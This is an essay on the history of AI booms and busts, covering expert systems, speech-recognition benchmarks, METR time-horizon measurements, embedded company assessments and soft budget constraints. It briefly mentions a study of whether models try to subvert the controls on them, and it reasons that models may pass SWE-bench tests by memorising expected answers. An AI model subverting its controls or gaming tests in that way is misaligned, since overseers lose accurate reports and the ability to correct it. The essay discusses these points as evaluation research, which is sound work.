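| Every start-up fails | The four best-known expert-system companies all survived until at least 1998 | Senator |
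| Large companies lose interest | Corporate AI groups lost money and standing, but some carried on under other names | Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get; DARPA cut AI by about a third and soon restored most of the money | Communications of the ACM; Roland and Shiman |
| Everybody renames their projects | Rule-based software became "business logic", and neural network researchers preferred "machine learning" | Communications of the ACM |

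Only the last prediction came true more or less in full, and it had already started to by the time of the 1984 panel. A man from a large company told the panel that his group was dropping the term "AI" and replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems".

McDermott proposed that researchers discipline themselves and educate the public, but this gave no one in particular a reason to act. A laboratory or company that promised less would have lost money to competitors that did not, the same problem Hans Moravec had described with ARPA's grants. Roger Schank told the panel that he got scared and started a company at the same time. He also said that someone from ARPA had complained to him of having more research money than researchers to spend it on.

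The officials and builders with the most influence were not alarmed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought little could be done about it, because "we're pretty much riding the whirlwind." An audience member reminded him that DARPA had abandoned speech research in the 1970s and asked whether that could happen again. Ohlander put the chances at nil. He was right about speech recognition, but within five years his agency had cut its funding for AI as a whole.

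Someone in the audience asked for examples of expert systems, other than XCON, that were operating successfully. John McDermott named three and mentioned a few more at DEC, but admitted that he was not involved with the three and did not know how their owners were using them (McDermott and colleagues). If the builder of the best-known system could not say how the others were performing, nobody in the room could tell whether the boom rested on results or on anecdotes. The warning was a forecast about mood, and the people who disagreed with it had no figures that could be proved wrong. Published counts of systems in daily use, with their costs, might have led investors to cut back earlier and more gradually, though it is hard to see which company would have volunteered them.

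### How deep was the winter?

The boom was at its height in August 1986, when about 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors came to the national conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), according to *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after that year, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

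Attendance reflects interest in the trade show as well as the research, however, and the two did not decline together. Researchers submitted 817 papers in 1986, about twice as many as in 1984, according to the introduction to the proceedings (Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues, 1986). The organisers of AAAI's 1990 conference said that submissions were still growing, even though the market for shells had collapsed. Attendance at this one conference is also a poor guide to later years. USC's Viterbi School of Engineering (2006) attributed a more recent decline in attendance to the field splitting into many separate meetings.

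Expert systems also survived the bust. In 1989 AAAI started a second conference for applications that were already in use. Senator counted the word "expert" in 6 of its 30 titles that year, 8 of 21 in 1991 and 5 of 16 in 1994, but only 1 of 17 in 1995. Three world congresses on expert systems attracted close to 800 papers from about 50 countries (Liebowitz (1997), in *Worldwide Perspectives and Trends in Expert Systems*). So companies kept deploying these programs for years after investors lost interest in the firms that sold the tools. Database makers such as Oracle added rule processing to their products, so many customers got some of the technology without buying anything called AI.

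Research funding is harder to measure. Haigh reports that AI grants became scarcer, which left fewer places for graduate students and junior researchers, but he gives no totals. He found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. The bust mainly hurt people early in their careers, who are the hardest to trace because someone who never got a grant seldom appears in a history of the field.

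South Korea had no such winter. In *Hangul and the "Spring" of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, Shin (2018) reports that the field grew through the late 1980s and early 1990s with government and industry funding. She counts publications with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence", which include some brain science, and she does not say how much funding there was. The growth still seems real, since Korean researchers hosted the first International Conference on Neural Information Processing in 1994, with 300 papers from twenty countries.

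The leaders of Korean AI had trained in the United States and come home around 1985. Kim Jin-Hyung, who chaired their new association, complained in its May 1986 newsletter that the press exaggerated a few successes, and the association ran lectures and workshops to discourage inflated hopes. This caution did not stop the funding. The caution may not explain why South Korea avoided a bust, because the country had no large expert-system industry to collapse. Its military government was promoting computers, partly to gain legitimacy, and the democracy movement of 1987 created a demand for technology that ordinary people could use.

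### Did the bust redirect research?

Haigh argues that loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas, and that AI became more pluralistic while nobody was paying attention. The field was certainly more varied by the mid-1990s. But if the bust caused this, we would expect researchers to have developed the new approaches afterwards, or at least to have taken them up because the old ones had failed.

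Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, fits this account best. He complained in 1991 that AI had retreated into specialised subproblems and that nobody talked about reproducing the whole of human intelligence any more. Earlier robots had built a model of their surroundings, planned their actions in it and then tried to carry them out. Brooks pointed out that insects manage without much of a brain, and argued that robots should react directly to the world. He became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, and by the early 2000s the company he founded with his students had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners.

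The move to probability mattered more, but it started too early to be a result of the bust. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, was working on it by the mid-1980s. Symbolic AI treated statements as true or false. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but they calculated it by arbitrary rules, which can go badly wrong. Suppose one patient in a hundred has an infection, and a test detects 90 per cent of infections but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients, the test will flag 9 of the 10 who are infected and 99 of the 990 who are not, so a positive result means only about an 8 per cent chance of infection. A rule that concluded infection with confidence 0.9 from a positive test would overstate that chance by a factor of about eleven.

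Pearl's *Bayesian networks* let a computer do this arithmetic for many connected facts at once. The network records which facts directly influence which others, with a probability for each influence, and updates every estimate when new evidence arrives. If a second test, independent of the first, also comes back positive, the patient's chance of infection rises to 45 per cent. Pearl published his main book on the subject in 1988. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made probability central to their 1995 textbook, which soon became standard.

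IBM had begun even earlier, taking up speech recognition in the 1970s to find new uses for its mainframes. Fred Jelinek's group there collected a vast amount of text and calculated how often one word followed another, without trying to make a computer understand language. When a sound could be either "wine" or "whine", the computer could use these frequencies to choose "wine" after "a glass of". Digital text was scarce, and the group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case.

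By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence. In the late 1980s the group applied the same statistical methods to machine translation, which most American funders had abandoned after ALPAC. IBM did not consider this work AI. When statistical methods replaced hand-written grammar rules in mainstream language research around 1992, the field was adopting an approach that IBM had been developing outside it for some fifteen years.

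The bust may have made AI researchers more willing to adopt statistical methods. Academics who had seen expert systems fail had more reason to listen to Pearl, and students choosing a subject had less reason to study rule-based systems. Jack Schwartz at DARPA had cut funding for expert systems and, at about the same time, started a small neural network programme. But statistical methods would probably have spread anyway, because they needed computing power and storage, and both were becoming much cheaper in these years.

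South Korea provides some evidence for this second explanation, because researchers there moved towards neural networks without a bust at home. They had chosen to work on recognising handwritten Korean, so that people could use a computer without a keyboard or any English. Many Korean characters look alike, which made the problem hard for the usual methods, and by 1992 two researchers wrote that existing approaches to AI might be mistaken. They could also read about American disappointments, but the reason they gave was the difficulty of recognising handwritten Korean.

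Pluralism also produced dead ends. *Case-based reasoning*, in which a program stores past problems with their solutions and adapts the closest match to solve a new problem, dominated AAAI's 1990 conference. Many applications only looked up similar cases without adapting their solutions. Artificial life, which set self-copying programs to compete inside a computer, attracted much interest in the early 1990s and then faded.

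### The return of neural networks

The bust deserves the least credit for neural networks, which AI researchers had set aside long before. Minsky and Papert's 1969 result concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A unit in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose it has two inputs and should switch on when exactly one of them is on. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* cannot be negative. Each input alone must switch the unit on, so both weights must be greater than *t*. Together the weights then exceed 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on, and no choice of weights can solve the problem.

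A middle layer removes the difficulty. One middle unit can detect that at least one input is on, and another that both are. The output unit then switches on only when the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers lacked a good way to train such a network, because when the output is wrong it is not obvious which of the many weights caused the error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how *backpropagation* could solve this. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output, then works back layer by layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. It adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with many more examples.

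At the peak of the boom, mainstream AI was not teaching neural networks at all. Haigh found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Three of the authors had written their doctorates under Minsky. The major textbooks of the period taught only symbolic methods. Patrick Winston's, the most widely used of the early ones, never mentioned neural networks, and Elaine Rich's had only two sentences on them, both dismissive.

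Neural networks survived in other fields, where engineers studied them as pattern recognition and psychologists as models of the mind. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had trained in psychology and then in AI at Edinburgh, the laboratory at the centre of the Lighthill affair. Hinton was teaching at Carnegie Mellon in 1986 but soon left for the University of Toronto, partly because he opposed the work of American computer scientists on Reagan's missile defence programme. His later collaborators made Canada the centre of the method he called deep learning. Rivalry with the Soviet Union had brought Carnegie Mellon much of its research funding, but it also helped to drive away Hinton, who became central to the field.

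Abandoning neural networks looks like a mistake, although AI's own leading researchers did more to cause it than any funder. How much this delayed progress is unclear. Backpropagation needs a great deal of data and computing power, which laboratories in the 1970s did not have. Bell Labs began applying neural networks to handwritten digits from the US Postal Service in the mid-1980s, but commercial cheque-reading machines did not use the technology until 1996. Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. In 2009 Hinton and two students needed only months to match a speech recogniser that Microsoft had been developing for over a decade. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program he built with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, easily beat all its rivals in a public competition. More money in 1975 might have produced backpropagation sooner, but it probably would not have produced AlexNet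 any sooner.

The commercial bust may have delayed the reunion of machine learning with the rest of AI. "Artificial intelligence" had become an embarrassing label, and machine learning researchers felt more at home at their own conferences. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited them onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

### Senator's comparison with language models

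Senator wrote his paper soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and asked whether large language models would follow the same path. To measure the boom, he counted papers at AAAI's main conference with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title. He found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The 1982 conference had nine with "expert" in the title.

Such counts exaggerate the difference, because the conference is now far larger. His figures for papers on applications in use allow a fairer comparison. In 2025, 4 of these 9 papers mentioned language models in their titles. In 1989, 6 of 30 had "expert" in the title and another 6 had "knowledge". Nine papers is a tiny sample, but by this measure language models were about as prominent among working applications as expert systems had been.

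Senator also sees commercial parallels, such as the high failure rate of companies' generative AI pilot projects, which a 2025 MIT estimate put at 95 per cent. He expects language models to become one component of larger systems, as rules did. Of his three possible endings, he hopes for the one in which expectations slowly become realistic, but does not rule out an explosion that transforms the world. He describes a worse route to disillusionment, in which companies racing each other release systems they do not understand, cause a disaster and bring on harsh regulation and a collapse in funding.

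The history of the shells supports only part of the analogy. Connecting a new program to a company's old databases is still hard, and customers who underestimate the work will be disappointed, as they were in 1987. But expert systems failed mainly because people had to write down new knowledge by hand for every task, whereas a language model has already learned broad knowledge from text. Today's AI chips also come from some of the richest companies in the world, while the specialised hardware of the 1980s came from small firms selling mostly to laboratories. Senator deliberately leaves aside how far the models can improve. They have improved quickly since he wrote, which makes the explosion he describes harder to dismiss than it was in 2025.

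## Can testing correct claims about AI without a bust?

The customers who gave up on expert-system shells learned that the claims were wrong by buying and trying the software, which was slow and expensive. By then speech researchers had a cheaper check. From 1987, DARPA scored the laboratories it funded on the same recordings. Speech recognition was one of the few parts of AI that got more money from Jack Schwartz while he cut the rest, although less than twenty years earlier a leading American research manager had accused the field of using deceit to get funding.

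### Pierce's letter

John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, published his letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1969. He argued on scientific grounds that people hear very little of what others say and guess the rest from what they know. Furui (2015) recounts in *Whither Speech Recognition?* that native English speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

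In the rest of the letter, Pierce compared the researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" who built elaborate systems that failed in some obscure way, so nobody learned anything. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". He thought money kept coming because speech was glamorous, and that the glamour blinded recipients as much as funders.

John McCarthy drafted a reply that November. He argued that a machine that took dictation would be worth having because most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type. Raj Reddy's program could already recognise 100 words with 95 per cent accuracy as fast as people spoke them. McCarthy admitted that this was not good enough, but he thought a computer ten times faster might make it useful. He also suspected that Pierce, who had ended speech recognition work at Bell Laboratories, was really writing for the people who funded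 such research elsewhere. But he accepted that the results of experiments were often obscure, because computer scientists had not yet agreed on what a good experiment was. A funder could act on that complaint without deciding whether McCarthy or Pierce was right about the future of speech recognition.

Pierce turned out to be too pessimistic, because the statistical methods of Fred Jelinek's group at IBM needed no understanding of language. A visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted speech recognition work at Bell Laboratories after a gap of some years.

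### Harpy and the missing years

ARPA began its five-year speech programme two years after Pierce's letter, so the letter did not end government funding at once. Harpy, the program that came closest to ARPA's goals, was mainly the work of Bruce Lowerre, a doctoral student of Reddy's at Carnegie Mellon, according to *The DARPA SUR Program*, a chapter of an online history by kube-dojo. Each sentence Harpy could accept was a path through one large network of sounds. The program compared a recording with many paths at once and dropped those that fitted badly.

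The difficulty of the task therefore depended on the grammar as well as the vocabulary. If a grammar allows only thirty words at each point in a sentence, the program has to choose among thirty, even if its vocabulary is a thousand words. A sponsor who fixes the vocabulary but not the grammar, the speakers or the background noise will get a result that both sides can interpret as they like, as happened with Harpy.

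The linguist Mark Liberman says there was no American research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986, and he blames Pierce's two attacks for this "funding winter". The timing fits this explanation poorly. The gap opened nine years after ALPAC and six years after the letter, and ARPA ran its whole speech programme in between, so the quarrel over Harpy looks like a more immediate cause. The gap also ended a little earlier than Liberman says, since DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984. Pierce's influence is easier to see in how DARPA organised the new programme, because an official who wanted money for speech now had to show that he would not be paying for glamour again.

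### One test for every team

Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, gets most of the credit for the solution, the *common task evaluation*, in which the sponsor scores every team on the same hidden test data with the same measure. But the foreword to the proceedings of a DARPA workshop in San Diego in March 1987 names a Commander Sears as the speech programme's manager, and he was already telling the laboratories to concentrate on measuring performance. The first of the benchmark tests took place that month.

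The sponsor chooses a task and pays people to record and transcribe speech. It gives most of the recordings to all the teams, who use them to build and tune their programs, and holds back the rest. On an agreed date, each team runs its program on the held-back recordings and hands in the output. A neutral body, in this case the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), compares the output with the correct transcripts and reports the scores.

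The usual score is the *word error rate*:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

*S* is the number of words the program replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it inserted and *N* the number of words the speaker said. Suppose the speaker says the eight words "send the two ships to the gulf tonight" and the program types "send two ships to the golf club tonight". It has dropped the first "the", replaced "gulf" with "golf" and inserted "club". That makes three errors in eight words, or 37.5 per cent.

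The three errors count equally, although losing "the" does no harm and the word "golf" ruins the order. A team can therefore improve its score by getting short, common words right, without making the program more useful. The recordings are also cleaner than those a program handles in real use. Speech engineers had a rule of thumb that systems performed two to four times worse in the field than in an evaluation, so a program with a 5 per cent error rate in the test might get 10 to 20 per cent of words wrong in an office.

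Even so, the scores let DARPA fund research with less reliance on researchers' claims of progress. Liberman argued, as the computational linguist Kenneth Church retells it, that the scheme was proof against glamour and deceit because a sponsor could see whether the error rate was falling. Without scores, a sponsor can reduce the risk of ending good projects too early only by being more patient with bad ones. With scores, it can drop an approach that has stopped improving and keep one that is improving slowly, which makes both mistakes less likely.

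Liberman also thinks no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. This is too strong, because DARPA was then funding the land vehicle and the expert-system tools on the basis of promises. The claim may hold for speech research, where people in the agency had reason to remember how the last programme ended.

Some researchers hated the tests. In Liberman's account, they felt they were back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over, and engineers who shared Pierce's views said that measuring would not turn water into gasoline. But laboratories that had objected to two tests a year were soon scoring their own programs every hour, which let them try many small changes and keep the ones that helped. Other groups joined without funding because taking part was worth the effort.

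Church thinks Wayne's real skill was finding government offices that needed the research and learning what would persuade them. Tests could not do this, and a falling error rate is not much use to a programme manager if no one in the government wants the result.

The tests also had a drawback, because a new method that starts out worse is hard to defend when a laboratory is scoring its program every hour. That probably helped to keep neural networks marginal in speech recognition. Baker, Deng, Glass and colleagues (2009), in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, called shared recordings and rigorous benchmarks critical to the field's progress. They also reported that the statistical method adopted in the early 1970s still predominated more than thirty years later, and that recognisers did much worse when conditions differed even slightly from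 those their builders had planned for. Once Geoffrey Hinton's students matched Microsoft's recogniser in 2009, however, the shared benchmarks made their result hard to dismiss, and the field changed direction without a funding cut.

### Measuring models by the hour

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs one of the most closely watched tests of general AI models. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the model takes. In the original study, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR timed people on the tasks and paid them extra for speed or success. People failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the tasks to the models and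 fitted a curve to their success rates. A model that completes 90 per cent of five-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 10 per cent of twelve-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour.

The estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) show both the growth and the uncertainty:

| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | Likely range (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
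| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and put the best public models at up to 27 hours. That is nearly five doublings in the twenty months since March 2025, when the figure was one hour.

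The human completion times behind METR's horizons are a weak point. In METR's January update, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Changing the set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and cut the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours. The trend is therefore a safer guide than any single horizon.

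Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A modest improvement could therefore take a model from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one, while going from thirty minutes to five hours took a much larger improvement. So some of the early growth in time horizons was easier than it looked, and the recent growth was more impressive.

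The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the acceleration it could measure was mostly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models by rewarding right answers. METR has begun to test judgement as well. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. It also reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

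The gap between test and use has grown since the days of speech recognition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such internal records with extrapolations from METR's data. It finds that, at 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's records and 41 times longer than those in Google's.

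Naam is right that real work is messier than a benchmark, but his ratios overstate the problem. He compares company records with other people's extrapolations rather than with METR's own measurements, and a company's records may include tasks that nobody could have finished. The choice of an 80 per cent success rate also matters a great deal. One of his comparisons implies that OpenAI's agents reach that rate only on tasks of about twelve minutes, yet they succeed almost half the time on tasks more than ten times as long. Both figures are accurate, so companies and sceptics can each quote the one that suits them.

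### How a good test wore out

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from public software projects, was for a time the most quoted test of AI programming. A model received the project's code and a description of the problem, and automated tests checked whether its change worked. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by paying programmers to remove unfair problems.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems during training and because many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI repeats both reasons in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

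The two faults push scores in opposite directions. Suppose the automated tests for 10 problems in every 100 reject correct answers. A perfect programmer would then score 90. A model that scores 92 must have passed at least two of those 10 problems, most likely by remembering the particular answers that the tests expect. Near the top of such a scale, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from better programming or better memory.

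DARPA had largely avoided this in speech by holding its test recordings back and replacing the whole set when it became too easy. After about five years it moved from a restricted vocabulary to unlimited words, natural grammar and spontaneous speech. SWE-bench Verified was public from the start so that outsiders could run it themselves, and companies train their models on much of the public internet. Like DARPA, METR has to keep replacing its tasks. In January it removed 15 and changed 53 others, and even the new set had few tasks that the latest models could not do.

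OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified and explained why, even though its own models had done well on it and no funding cut forced the decision.

### Assessors inside the companies

Public tests can cover only public models, and the companies have stronger unreleased ones. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR received no payment except free use of the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

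The estimate rests partly on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's score on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and models from all developers together gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

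METR's access to unreleased models mattered because outsiders could still believe that progress had not sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could have seen one jump and otherwise a steady rate of progress. That reading no longer fitted the data once METR added the unreleased models.

METR also judged that Anthropic had been too modest in public. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that the factor was above two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of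 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on the models it expected to build, not those it had.

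This is the kind of reality check a funding bust is supposed to provide, and it took less than a week. But readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". ALPAC, by contrast, had published its rating scales so that anyone could repeat the work. Redaction need not remove so much important evidence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that nothing the companies had removed was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

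There are still good reasons to believe METR. Its staff had expected less acceleration than they found, and METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic, judging that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. But Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public, and evidence that its models were speeding up its research would interest investors as well as alarm regulators. METR also says it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

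OpenAI has given outsiders less access. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would work inside the company. Apollo Research said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and that it may explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that he would give outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but agreed that it fell short of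 the pledge.

In the speech programme, DARPA chose the task and a neutral body reported the scores. OpenAI agrees with each assessor on what they may study, and it can redact their findings and ask for delays. The assessors see far more than an outside tester would, but only for as long as OpenAI finds it worthwhile to have them.

### Two kinds of claim

The strictest test of an AI claim so far came from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct, so nobody had to trust Anthropic, which had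 an interest in the result. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. They were wrong by decades about the date, but AI has now helped prove a theorem more important than they could reasonably have expected.

Forecasters have been changing their minds quickly, in both directions. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. They fell well short, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than usual. According to Mowshowitz, he was too cautious in 2026, when he expected a research speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. A week after METR put the speed-up near two, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards an earlier date for the full automation of AI research.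 He changed his view much less on whether progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it.

The AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote the widely read scenario "AI 2027", also shortened its forecasts that month. Everyone who worked on its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These forecasts are still opinions, and some depend on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. But the forecasters revised them within days of a measurement, without losing funding first.

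The business record looks different. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of the companies surveyed reported that AI had at least some effect on their operating profit. That is a low bar, and the share was the same as before, even though the models had been improving very fast.

A flat figure does not prove that the technology is disappointing its users. Firms need time to connect new software to old systems, as the buyers of expert-system shells discovered. Profit is also a poor measure of benefit in a competitive market. If every insurer uses AI to halve the cost of handling a claim, they may all cut their prices, so customers gain but no insurer's profit rises. But if a company has told its investors to expect large profits from AI, no time horizon will show whether it was right.

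### What would a bust correct now?

A laboratory can test a new model within weeks of its release. A company that builds a data centre may wait years to learn whether customers will pay enough to cover it, and must decide before then whether to build another. Suppose a firm doubles its spending every year and needs two years to find out whether the first year's investment paid off. By then it will have spent three times the first year's amount, and will probably have planned to spend four times that amount in the third year. Errors about returns can therefore grow much larger than errors about capability before anyone corrects them.

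A bust would mostly correct financial errors about what customers will pay, how many suppliers the market can support, and how much computing capacity it needs. Investors would find out which companies depended on the next round of funding, whatever their valuations. Even on these questions, customers would probably learn before investors, as they did with expert-system shells. A bust would also be a crude test, because sound and hopeless companies may depend on the same frightened investors.

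A bust would do little to correct claims about what the models can do. If investors withdrew, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be correct, and nobody would know any more about whether a model can finish a 27-hour task or choose a good research question. A bust might even make the errors worse, because several of the mistakes that tests exposed in 2026 were underestimates, and people who saw share prices collapse could easily decide that the technology had never worked. People came to that conclusion about machine translation after the ALPAC report, although the committee had supported further research.

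A bust also wouldn't make Anthropic release the evidence it removed from METR's assessment, because the company's reason for removing it would hold as long as other developers were trying to catch up. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company so that at least legislators could read the full assessment.

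## Why might rivalry keep a failing programme alive?

Better tests don't help if a funder sees the bad result and keeps paying. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described this habit in 1979, while studying the state-owned firms of socialist economies. A firm that overspent could count on a subsidy, a loan or a better price from the state, so its managers worried little about losses. Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines it as a situation in which a project's managers can get more money once the project is under way than the funder would have thought worth granting at the start.

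Governments may keep failing programmes alive because they dislike closing factories, but a funder who cares only about profit can do the same, as Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*.

### Why funders pay twice

In their model, a borrower knows whether its project is quick or slow, but the bank finds out only after making a loan. Slow projects need a second loan and lose money overall, so the bank would never knowingly fund one. Once it has funded one by mistake, though, the first loan is already spent, and the bank often makes the second because that loan will bring in more than it costs. Borrowers with slow projects foresee this and apply. The bank would do better if it could promise to refuse them a second loan, but nobody would believe the promise.

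Dewatripont and Maskin propose spreading the money among several lenders. If the first bank has nothing left to lend, the borrower has to find another. The new lender cannot see how carefully the first bank has supervised the project, and it wants a share of the proceeds. The first bank then keeps only part of what good supervision earns, so it supervises less and the project is worth less. Suppose a second loan of 10 would bring back 12 if one bank held the whole project, but only 9 if two banks shared it. Two banks would refuse to lend the 10 that a single bank would lend, so borrowers with slow projects would stay away.

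A government usually wants more than profit. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, point out that a state that also values jobs has a stronger reason to rescue a slow project, because the rescue protects jobs too. A wish not to fall behind a rival strengthens the case for rescue in the same way.

A hypothetical agency funds projects that cost 10 each. A good project returns 30. A weak one returns 6, and only if the agency spends another 10 on it. If the agency counts only money, it will stop every weak project, because finishing one would mean paying 10 to get 6. But if the state also values each completed weak project at 5, for keeping the country from falling behind, the second payment brings 11 and finishing the project looks worthwhile. (The 30 for a good project already includes any such benefit.)

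The agency receives 6 good proposals and 4 weak ones, and cannot tell them apart at first.

| Policy | Weak proposals | Total cost | Money returned | Returned with strategic value | Net, with strategic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop weak projects | 4 | 100 | 180 | 180 | 80 |
| Rescue them | 4 | 140 | 204 | 224 | 84 |
| Rescue them, and 10 more weak proposals arrive | 14 | 340 | 264 | 334 | −6 |

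If nobody changes their behaviour, rescue is slightly better by the state's own measure, so an official who looks at struggling projects one at a time will make the right decision about each. The harm comes from the weak proposals that the policy attracts. A weak project that the agency starts and finishes costs 20 and is worth 11, a loss of 9, so even one more would more than cancel the gain of 4. With ten, the state loses 6 by its own measure and 76 in money.

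The conclusion depends on how much the state values keeping up. Below 4 per project, the state would not rescue anything. Above 14, a weak project would be worth more than the 20 it costs, and the state would be right to fund it from the outset. Between 4 and 14, the state pays to finish projects that it would have refused if it had known they were weak. A supporter of rescue therefore has to show either that falling behind would be bad enough to justify a project's whole cost, or that easy money will not attract more weak proposals.

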